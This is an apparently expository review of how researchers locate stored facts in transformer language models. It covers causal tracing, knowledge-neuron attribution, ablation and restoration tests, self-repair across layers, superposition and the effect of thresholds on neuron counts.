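# Where a Transformer Stores a Fact: Neurons, Layers, MLP Modules and Attention Heads as Units of Localisation

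## Facts, transformer parts and the meanings of "stored"

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 XL (2019) continues with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the connection has to come from the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Since the early 2020s, researchers looking for the responsible weights have variously pointed to a few neurons, a band of middle layers, the feed-forward networks inside the layers, and the attention heads that carry information from word to word. These parts differ greatly in size, and researchers do not all mean the same thing by "stored".

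Most of this work represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To test whether a model has the fact, researchers write the subject and relation as a sentence with the object missing and see how the model fills the gap. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced LAMA, one of the earliest tests of this kind, which scores a model by how highly it ranks the correct word among all the words in a fixed vocabulary.

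This is a thin notion of knowing, and it can both understate and overstate what a model knows. A model may miss a fact when the prompt is clumsy but produce it under another wording, so *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) points out that the score is only a lower bound. In that paper, putting a few worked examples of the same relation before the question improved predictions drastically. A right answer can also be a guess. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, collects results on BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. BERT's accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt, and some of its right answers came from surface cues, such as an Italian-sounding surname that hints at Italy. If a model guesses, a search for the stored fact will find the parts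 of the model that produce the guess.

### One prompt through the network

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the Space Needle prompt to explain its method. GPT-2 XL receives the prompt as seven tokens, the units of text in the model's vocabulary: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "downtown". The last token of the subject, a position that comes up often in this literature, is therefore the fragment "le".

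The model first replaces each token with a vector, which in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. From then on every position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. The value of the stream at one position after layer l is the hidden state h(l). Each layer contains an attention module, with output a(l), and an MLP module, with output m(l):

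h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

No layer overwrites anything. A later layer can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding roughly the opposite vector.

The attention module consists of parallel heads, 25 per layer in GPT-2 XL. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrices, and adds the weighted sum to the vector at the current position. The head's query and key matrices determine where it copies from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. The prediction depends only on the final hidden state at "downtown", so anything the network computes from "Space Needle" has to reach that last position through one or more heads.

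The MLP module, or feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It has two matrices with a non-linear function σ between them, and the intermediate units are its neurons. Neuron j has a key vector k(j), which comes from the first matrix, and a value vector v(j), which comes from the second. For an input vector x, the neuron's activation is s(j) = σ(k(j)·x), and the module's output is the sum of s(j)·v(j) over all neurons. An idealised "Seattle neuron" would have a key that matches states for Seattle landmarks and a value that pushes the output towards "Seattle". *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many modern models add a gating matrix, so the description of a neuron as one key and one value fits GPT-2 and BERT better than it fits most current systems.

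After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state at "downtown" by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Because the final state is the sum of the starting vector and everything the modules added at that position, a researcher can work out how much each module raised the logit of "Seattle" by itself, which is called the module's direct effect. The sum is exact only if one treats the final normalisation, which rescales the vector before the unembedding, as a constant. The "logit lens" applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state instead, giving a quick look at which words already score highly. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes this and related techniques.

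### How many parts there are

Each transformer layer consists of an attention module, which contains heads, and an MLP module, which contains neurons. BERT-base, the smallest model in regular use for this research, has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total (Dai et al., 2021, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*).

*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) lists GPT-2 XL with 48 layers, 25 heads per layer and a hidden size of 1,600. That makes 1,200 heads in total, which matches the figure in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026). The MLP in GPT-2 small is four times as wide as the hidden state (3,072 against 768), according to the configuration in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026). The same ratio would give GPT-2 XL 6,400 neurons per layer. The row for a larger model uses the architecture figures in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges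 in Large Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 6,400 | 307,200 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 |

These counts apply at each token position, so in GPT-2 XL the seven-token prompt produces 336 hidden states after the layers, 8,400 head outputs and about 2.15 million neuron activations. A claim about "a few neurons" therefore comes from a search over several thousand times as many candidates as the search behind a claim about "the middle layers".

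The word "layer" is also ambiguous. It can refer to what layer 15 adds, a(15) + m(15), or to the hidden state after layer 15, which contains everything that all fifteen layers have added at that position. An experiment that copies the hidden state from one run to another copies all of these contributions, so it can produce a large effect at layer 15 even if layer 15 itself contributed nothing.

### Three things "stored" can mean

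Suppose somebody reports that GPT-2 XL stores the location of the Space Needle at layer 15, at the token "le".

In the weakest sense of "stored", the hidden state at that location carries the information. Evidence for this can come from decoding, where a small classifier (a probe) or the logit lens recovers "Seattle" from the vector. It can also come from transplanting, where the researcher copies the state into a run that lacks the information and the model produces the answer again. Transplanting is better evidence because a vector can contain information that no later part uses. Rai and colleagues make the same distinction between what a model's activations encode and how the model uses it.

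Even a successful decoding describes only one moment in the computation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers added vectors that pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of around −0.2 on average and as low as −0.4. If layers simply built on each other, these vectors would be unrelated or point in similar directions. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. So a probe may find a fact in one layer's output that the next layer partly removes. The effect is absent in GPT-2, on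 which Meng and colleagues ran their main experiments, which is one reason for caution in applying GPT-2 results to newer models.

On a stronger reading of the report, a component's computation supplies the fact, so the stream lacks "Seattle" before the component acts and contains it afterwards. Testing this requires separating the component from the state that passes through it. Meng and colleagues put a clean hidden state into a run with a corrupted subject while freezing the MLP modules at that token, so that the modules could not respond to the clean state. Clean states in the lowest layers then no longer restored the answer, while those in higher layers kept most of their effect. The natural interpretation is that a low-layer state identifies the subject, MLP modules further up turn this into facts about the subject, and a higher-layer state already contains the result.

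The strongest reading of "stored" concerns the weights alone. When no prompt is running, there are no hidden states or component outputs, only matrices, yet the model in some sense still has the fact. Evidence for this reading has to come from the matrices. One kind is a change to particular weights that alters the answer about the Space Needle under many wordings but leaves the answers about other towers as they were. Another is an inspection of the weights that shows that the subject's key leads to the object's value. Meng and colleagues sought the first kind in the second half of their paper, using a form of model editing, which means changing weights so that the model gives a different answer.

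A fact can be stored in one of these senses but not in another. Given the prompt "The Space Needle, Seattle's best-known landmark, is in downtown", an attention head can copy "Seattle" from earlier in the prompt. The head then supplies the answer and the hidden state at the end of the prompt carries it, even if the weights do not contain the triple. The weights can also hold the Space Needle's location while the model processes a recipe, with no trace of the fact in any hidden state.

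### What every method settles beforehand

Before a tracing method yields a single number, its user has made five choices.

1. Which units are candidates. A method that scores only MLP neurons will never report an attention head, however much the head matters.

2. Which token position to examine. Meng and colleagues found that MLP modules mattered most at the last token of the subject and attention modules most at the last token of the prompt. Somebody who had looked only at the end of the prompt would have gone home with a different theory.

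3. What to do to the unit. Researchers set its output to zero, to its average over many texts or to its value on another prompt, or they add random noise to the input. Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the objection that zeros and averages push the model too far from any state it could reach by itself. Using another prompt avoids some of this, but then the choice of prompt decides what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Values from "The Louvre is in" pick out the parts that deal with the landmark. Values from an Italian translation pick out the parts that track the language, and the machinery of factual recall may not show up at all.

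4. Which output to measure. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right word; other groups use its logit, or the gap between its logit and that of a wrong answer. This is less innocent than it looks. One extra logit for "Seattle" lifts its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6%. The same push from the same part can look decisive or negligible.

5. Where to draw the line. Every unit gets some score, so a count such as "three neurons" depends on a threshold. For their knowledge neurons, the neurons that an attribution method picks out as contributing strongly to an answer, Dai and colleagues kept those with at least 0.2 times the highest score on each prompt, then tuned a second threshold until the average count lay between two and five.

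The last of these deserves particular suspicion, because a small number of neurons partly reflects the experimenter's choices as well as the model, and the published count does not show how much each contributes.

### Restoring a part and removing it

The interventions are of two kinds. To test whether a part is sufficient for the answer, a researcher can start from a run in which the model has lost the answer, restore that part's value from an intact run and see whether the answer returns. Causal tracing, the method of Meng and colleagues, works this way. To test whether a part is necessary, the researcher can remove it from an intact run (ablation) and see whether the answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

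For example, suppose two components, A and B, both contribute to the answer "Seattle". Both work in the clean run but fail in the corrupted run.

| How A and B combine | Ablate A in the clean run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either alone yields the answer | No effect, since B still works | Full effect |
| The answer needs both | Full effect | No effect, since B is still corrupted |

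Ablation alone misses both components in the first case, and restoration alone misses both in the second. Searching step by step does not solve the problem. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) works through a greedy search by restoration where the answer needs both parts. Restoring the first part changes nothing, so the search discards it as irrelevant. Restoring the second then brings the answer back, so the search reports only that part. If the order is reversed, it reports only the other part.

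Real components mostly add graded amounts, so whether one component is enough or both are needed also depends on the rival words. Suppose "Seattle" starts at 0 logits and A and B each add 2. If the strongest rival word is at 1, either component is enough to make "Seattle" the top prediction. If the rival is at 3, both are needed. A researcher who measured logits would credit A and B with 2 each in both cases, and would see a difference only by measuring whether "Seattle" came out on top.

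A restored part is "sufficient" only given everything the corruption left alone, which in causal tracing includes the words "is in downtown". Its output also reflects what earlier parts computed. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". When both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output brings back the answer, but restoring the head's output does not. Corrupting the parts of an intact run one at a time shows that the head and the embedding of "Peace" are also necessary, so it would be wrong to conclude from restoration alone that the neuron produces the answer by itself.

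Philosophers of causation know these difficulties well. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has inherited the known defects of the counterfactual theory, which defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have occurred. When two causes are each sufficient, the effect depends on neither, so interventions on one part at a time will systematically miss them. A second defect is that dependence does not always pass along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, an early part of a network can determine what a later part does, and the answer can depend on the later part, yet removing the early part can leave the answer unchanged.

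Ablating A and B together would reveal cases where either one alone is enough. But pairs are hard to test exhaustively, since GPT-2 XL has 719,400 pairs of heads and about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and redundancy may involve more than two components. In practice, researchers settle for converging evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, calls for restoration that brings the behaviour back, ablation that destroys it, a simpler substitute circuit that preserves it, and an effect that carries over to held-out examples. Few claims about where a fact is stored meet all four criteria.

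### Later layers make up for what is missing

The two-component table assumes that B behaves the same whether or not A is there. In language models this is often false.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues encountered the problem in factual recall in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, each giving a subject and a relation. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when one replaces the layer's output with values from other prompts and lets the change propagate through the rest of the network. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating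 a layer also disturbs everything downstream.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and remeasured the direct effects of all the later ones. In their example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute far more than in the intact run. Late MLP modules usually lower the leading answer's logit, and they lower it less when the attention layer that promotes that answer is missing. Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. This compensation explained the most variance in the downstream changes, 92%, after ablations at layer 23.

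Earlier researchers had suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues could rule out dropout as a general explanation because their model was trained without it.

Ablating whole layers is a coarse test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated it with single attention heads and with ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. By their measure, if a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found such repair in several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, it varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the ablation improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of the repair came passively from the final normalisation,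 which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the normalisation magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism would account for the rest.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that one does. They gave four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters statements built from known facts and asked for a verdict, true or false. In each model one or two MLP neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues turned the signal in these core neurons down by degrees, along a scale λ that runs from +1 (intact) through 0 (no difference between true and false statements) to −1 (the signal of the opposite verdict), and watched what parts further downstream did. A backup that switches on in an emergency should stay flat for a while and then rise. The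 responses mostly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here E is the downstream part's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the share that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A part with a negative slope counteracts the core in every ordinary run, and ablating the core only removes the contribution that the part was counteracting. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three settings, and these predicted intermediate settings well, with an out-of-sample R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

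The two accounts differ on where a fact is located. A true backup would be a second source of the answer, so the fact would have two locations. A released counterweight only stops opposing the answer and contains no copy of the fact, which leaves one source. The evidence favours the counterweight account for this task, but Ahmad and colleagues had selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and judging a statement is a different task from producing "Seattle". Their result also fits poorly with the earlier one on normalisation, since normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they audited.

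How compensation changes with model size is unsettled. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablations, in several models, of the five main induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. The ablation removed as much as 63.7% of the benefit from repetition in one model but only 3.6% in GPT-2 large, and the larger models showed the smallest losses. But GPT-2 large has 720 heads, so the result may mean that many heads were already doing the same work and responded little or not at all to the damage.

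In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared how well models of different sizes compensate for equal damage. They used six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, and a task that required retrieving a name from earlier in the prompt. In each model, they ablated the heads that retrieve the name until those heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than the full loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, recovered about a quarter. Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the leading answer. These heads subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest model had far more to regain when they suppressed the answer less.

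In the same analysis of GPT-2 XL, the network recovered 0.97 logits after the ablation of its ten strongest retrieval heads. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the net response of all the other heads and MLP modules. The 0.51 could reflect backup in the full sense or more counterweights, and a single ablation is not enough to distinguish the two.

Name retrieval involves no stored fact, so the trend may not hold for facts about the Space Needle. If it does hold, ablation is most misleading in small models, which are the models researchers have mostly used when localising facts.

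## Single neurons as the place of a fact

The MLP neuron is the smallest unit to which researchers have assigned a fact. The idea builds on *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which treats the MLP module as a memory in which each neuron's key and value form one entry. An older design called a neural memory works in almost the same way, but it passes the match scores through a softmax, so its entries' weights sum to one. The MLP module doesn't have this constraint, and hundreds of its neurons can be active at once.

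This description fits any MLP module, even an untrained one, so it can't show that the keys match anything meaningful. Geva and colleagues tested whether they do in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. For each of ten sampled neurons per layer, they computed the activation on every opening fragment of every training sentence and kept the 25 fragments with the highest values. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers, the fragments often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". From about layer 10 upwards, the fragments more often shared a topic, such as television series, or a relation, such as being part of a group.

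The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix to see which word it promoted most, then checked whether that word came next in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times better than chance but still low. Many of the clearest successes were stock phrases, and completing a phrase doesn't show that a neuron stores a fact such as where the Space Needle is. For example, one neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", and 92% of the fragments that activate it most strongly continue with that word, as in "owing in large part".

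A single neuron also seldom determined the whole module's top word. In a test on 4,000 pieces of held-out text, a typical piece activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In every layer, the module's top word differed from the top word of every individual neuron in at least 68% of cases. When a neuron's top word did match the module's, it was usually a common word like "the" or "of". Geva and colleagues suggested that single neurons may hold very common patterns, while most outputs combine many neurons.

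### Knowledge attribution

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* applies this view to facts. Dai and colleagues gave BERT-base prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every MLP neuron at the blank by its contribution to the probability of "Dublin". Let w̄ be the neuron's actual activation, and let P(w) be the probability of "Dublin" when the researcher sets that activation to w. The score is

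Attr = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(α·w̄) dα

where P′ is the slope of P, that is, how fast the probability changes as the activation changes. In words, one raises the activation from zero to its actual value, measures the slope along the way and accumulates the result. This technique is called integrated gradients. The slope at the actual value alone would mislead, since a neuron that has already pushed "Dublin" to 99% has almost nothing left to add there. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 evenly spaced steps:

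Attr ≈ (w̄/20) · [P′(w̄/20) + P′(2w̄/20) + … + P′(w̄)]

If nothing else changes along the path, the exact integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from setting this neuron to zero. The score is then equivalent to a single-neuron ablation and, like ablation, gives a value near zero for a neuron with a working duplicate.

Dai and colleagues must have used a shortcut, because they report an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. Following a separate path for each of the 36,864 neurons, at 20 steps and with nine prompts, would take about 6.6 million runs of the network. Presumably they scaled all the neurons of a layer together and computed its 3,072 slopes at once. The scores within a layer would then add up to the effect of zeroing all its neurons at the blank. Two duplicates in the same layer would share the credit, while duplicates in different layers could still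 mask each other's effects.

Dai and colleagues used two filters to select neurons from the scores. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score. Of these, they kept only the neurons that passed the first filter on more than a set share of the different wordings of the same fact, initially 70%. They reasoned that neurons for the fact should recur across wordings, while neurons for the syntax or vocabulary of one prompt should drop out. The prompts came from PARAREL, a collection of expert-written templates, which supplied 34 relations with nearly nine wordings each and 27,738 facts in all.

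For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure with a cruder score, the neuron's activation itself.

| Result on BERT-base | Knowledge attribution | Activation as score |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when the neurons are set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
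| Change when their activation is doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Most of the neurons that attribution selected were in the topmost layers. The percentages in the last two rows are relative changes, so a 29% drop takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. That is a large drop for four neurons out of 36,864, but the model still keeps, on average, more than two thirds of its probability for the right answer after losing the neurons that supposedly store the fact.

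The result of the suppression test partly depends on how the neurons were selected. Dai and colleagues' attribution method selects neurons by how much the probability of the correct answer changes as their activation moves between zero and its actual value. Suppression sets the activation back to zero, so the selection nearly guarantees a large drop in that probability. The baseline selects neurons by their activation alone, which doesn't guarantee a drop. Doubling the activation is a better test because it takes the neurons outside the range used to score them.

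"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also examines which texts activate a fact's neurons. On web texts that mentioned both the subject and the object of the fact, with the object masked, the neurons had an average activation of 0.485. The average was 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject, with random words masked, and −0.018 on random prompts. For Ireland and Dublin, the strongest activation came from a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and the weakest came from sentences that named both places without saying that Dublin is the capital.

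These results would fit a detector for the relation about as well as a detector for the fact. Neither control group consisted of texts about other countries and their capitals, so a neuron that responds whenever the blank calls for a capital city would produce similar numbers. Another experiment by Dai and colleagues suggests that some of the neurons do respond to relations. When they set the value vectors of the 20 neurons that came up most often among facts about birthplaces to zero, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts, roughly doubled for birthplaces and rose by only 1.1% for other relations. But two facts with the same relation share on average only 1.23 of about four neurons, so relation detectors can't account for all the neurons identified for a fact.

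### How the method fixes the count

Dai and colleagues adjusted the sharing threshold for each relation, in steps of five percentage points, until the average number of neurons per fact lay between two and five. The resulting average of 4.13 therefore doesn't measure how many neurons a fact occupies, because the procedure ruled out an average of 40 regardless of BERT's internals.

Suppose a fact has four wordings and seven candidate neurons. The invented scores below are fractions of the highest score on each prompt.

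| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| F | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With a cut-off of 0.2, neurons A and B pass on all four prompts, C and D on three, and the others on one each. The sharing threshold requires a neuron to pass on more than 70% of the prompts, which here means at least three, so the fact has four knowledge neurons. With a cut-off of 0.1, six neurons pass on every prompt, and with 0.4, only A and B remain. If the cut-off stays at 0.2 but the sharing threshold rises from 70% to 75%, a neuron has to pass on all four prompts, and the count falls from four to two.

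Other papers that use such scores set the number of neurons more explicitly. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), which looks for the neurons that let language models spell words letter by letter, keeps the top 1% for each token. On BERT-base, that rule would select about 370 neurons, whereas Dai and colleagues report four. Neither count is wrong, but they don't measure how many neurons a fact takes up. It is more informative to measure how much of the answer depends on a set of neurons of a given size.

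The choice of candidates matters as much as the threshold. Dai and colleagues left out attention heads and scored MLP neurons only at the blank. They did not score neurons at the last token of the subject, where Meng and colleagues found MLP modules most important in GPT-2 XL. Searching only at the blank favours neurons that help turn information into a particular word, and Geva and colleagues had found such neurons mainly in the upper layers.

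The layers that contain the selected neurons also differ between kinds of model. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) modified the score to compare each neuron with its value on a masked prompt instead of with zero, and to add up the results over the prompt's words. The selected neurons were again mostly in the last layers of multilingual BERT, but in a multilingual GPT model they were in the early, middle and last layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a GPT model refines its prediction from layer to layer, but did not test this explanation.

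### One neuron, many uses

Even a perfect score would not settle whether a neuron is the right unit. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The annotators in Geva and colleagues' experiment found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, some related and some not. The text fragments that most strongly activated one neuron in layer 5 mostly ended in "press", as in pressing a button, but the neuron also responded to fragments about the news media.

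Dai and colleagues' results imply that facts often share neurons. They assigned an average of 4.13 neurons to each of 27,738 facts, making almost 115,000 assignments to 36,864 neurons. That is about three facts per neuron in this test set alone, and more in the top layers, where most of the selected neurons are. Two facts with different relations rarely share a neuron, but with so many facts, one neuron can still belong to several.

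The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A layer with four neurons can distinguish six facts if each fact activates a different pair: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 2 and 4, or 3 and 4. To detect a fact, a later layer adds the activations of its two neurons. If each active neuron contributes 1 and only one fact is active, that fact's pair sums to 2 and every other pair to at most 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them. If the first and last facts are active together, all four neurons are on and all six facts appear to be present, a problem called interference. The scheme therefore works only when few facts are active at once, which is plausible because most texts involve very few of the facts a model stores. A layer of 3,072 neurons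 has about 4.7 million pairs, although interference would prevent a model from using them all.

In this toy layer, an attribution method would correctly attribute the first fact to neurons 1 and 2. But neuron 1 also contributes to two other facts, so setting it to zero damages all three. The first fact corresponds to the combination of neurons 1 and 2, which a ranking of single neurons does not describe.

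In real models, suppressing or amplifying the neurons attributed to a fact also changes unrelated facts. Chen and colleagues applied the original method to multilingual BERT and compared the change in the target fact with the change in a randomly chosen fact of a different type. For English, the ratios for suppression and amplification summed to 3.9, an average of about two, so the unrelated fact changed roughly half as much as the target. Their modified score raised the sum only to 4.0. Such side effects could come from superposition or from neurons that contribute to predictions of any kind.

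### One fact, several sets of neurons

The toy example gives each fact one combination. Chen and colleagues found facts that seemed to have more than one, and called this "degeneracy", a biological term for different structures that can do the same job. They call a set of knowledge neurons degenerate if the answer survives when any part of the set is suppressed, but not when the whole set is. They distinguish this from plain redundancy because each neuron may also serve other facts, so deleting one could impair the recall of those facts.

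Checking every subset of n neurons takes on the order of 2ⁿ tests, so Chen and colleagues limited the search to pairs. They first suppressed each knowledge neuron alone and kept those that barely changed the probability of the correct answer. They then suppressed these in pairs and recorded the pairs that changed it a lot. They found such pairs in multilingual BERT and GPT and also in monolingual BERT and GPT-2, so the pairs don't exist simply because a multilingual model stores each fact once per language.

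This definition can also pick out neurons that are not substitutes for each other. Suppose the right answer leads the only other likely answer by 4 logits, with neurons A and B contributing 2 each. The right answer's probability is 98% with both neurons, 88% without either one, and 50% without both. A test that allows a loss of up to 15 percentage points when one neuron is removed, and requires a loss of at least 40 when both are, would classify A and B as degenerate. Yet their contributions to the logit simply add, and the softmax produces the sharp fall in probability. Evidence of true substitution would have to show that the answer's logit, too, stays roughly the same until the last neuron is removed.

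A follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), extends the analysis beyond pairs. It groups knowledge neurons into clusters by the strength of the connections between them and keeps the clusters that can each express the fact alone. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's clusters lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. When Chen and colleagues reran the pair method on the new data, suppressing both neurons lowered the probability by only 0.9%. The evidence for degeneracy is therefore weak at the level of single neurons and better for clusters, though the softmax could again account for part of the larger drop when all clusters are suppressed.

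If facts do have several sources, a short list of a fact's knowledge neurons can be accurate even though most of that fact is stored elsewhere. When Dai and colleagues suppressed a fact's knowledge neurons, the model still gave the correct answer some probability. This result is equally consistent with a fact that has several sources and one spread thinly over many neurons.

### Searching where the answer is known

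The evaluations so far judge a method by the effect of the neurons it finds, because nobody knows where a pretrained model stores a fact. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by putting information into neurons they chose. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older text. For each sentence they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP value vectors and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether five methods could identify the altered neurons.

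All five methods, including Dai and colleagues' integrated gradients, did far better than random guessing. Integrated gradients performed about as well as Zero-Out, which removes one neuron at a time, and mostly better than ranking by activation. The two methods adapted from network pruning did best. One of them, Hard Concrete, attaches an adjustable gate to each neuron and trains the gates to keep the sentence memorised while closing as many as possible. When the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and the method selected 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the right ones in three of four models. At those percentages, even a method that found every right neuron would also select four wrong ones for each.

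Chang and colleagues think the pruning methods perform best because they evaluate many neurons jointly. Zero-Out measures the exact effect of removing each neuron, yet its top neurons were not the most effective group to remove. This is consistent with neurons compensating for each other or working in combination, and it weakens the case for any list based on individual scores.

Their second test used text the models had memorised in pretraining, including Bible verses, web addresses, poems and postal addresses. They removed the top 0.5% of neurons in every layer except the lowest, about 1,500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and measured how many tokens of the target text the model still predicted correctly. The table gives the change in percentage points.

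| Model | Method | Target text | Other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | Random neurons | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Random neurons | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The methods clearly find neurons that matter for the target text, but those neurons also affect other texts. The method that erased the target best did more damage to other texts. Removing the neurons for one postal address made GPT-2 XL worse at other addresses. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether Hard Concrete is imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts.

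In GPT-2 XL, removing about 300 of the top neurons across all layers erased the target text much more effectively than removing the same number from any one layer. The only exception was layer 1, where removal also ruined the other texts. A memorised text thus appears to depend on neurons spread over many layers.

Both tests are limited as evidence about facts, because a model may store a verbatim passage differently from a fact triple. The injection test also shares the central assumption of the methods it examines, since Chang and colleagues put the information only into MLP neurons. It shows that attribution can find a concentrated change in MLP weights, but not whether pretraining concentrates facts in that way.

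### Tests since 2025

Researchers have continued to extend neuron scoring to newer architectures. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), for example, ranks neurons, including units inside the attention modules, by their effect on the answer's log-probability. Such extensions make the method usable on more models, but they don't test whether a high score means that a neuron stores anything.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) tested whether these neurons are specific to particular facts, using an old model, GPT-2 small. Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' score to the last MLP module with 20 factual prompts and listed the top 20 neurons for each. If these neurons stored particular facts, the lists for "Paris" and "Jupiter" should differ. But eight neurons each appeared on 16 to 19 of the 20 lists. On average, each list also included 7.3 neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance, from a group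 of 27 that Balogh had already identified as doing general work, such as promoting function words or suppressing unsuitable candidates.

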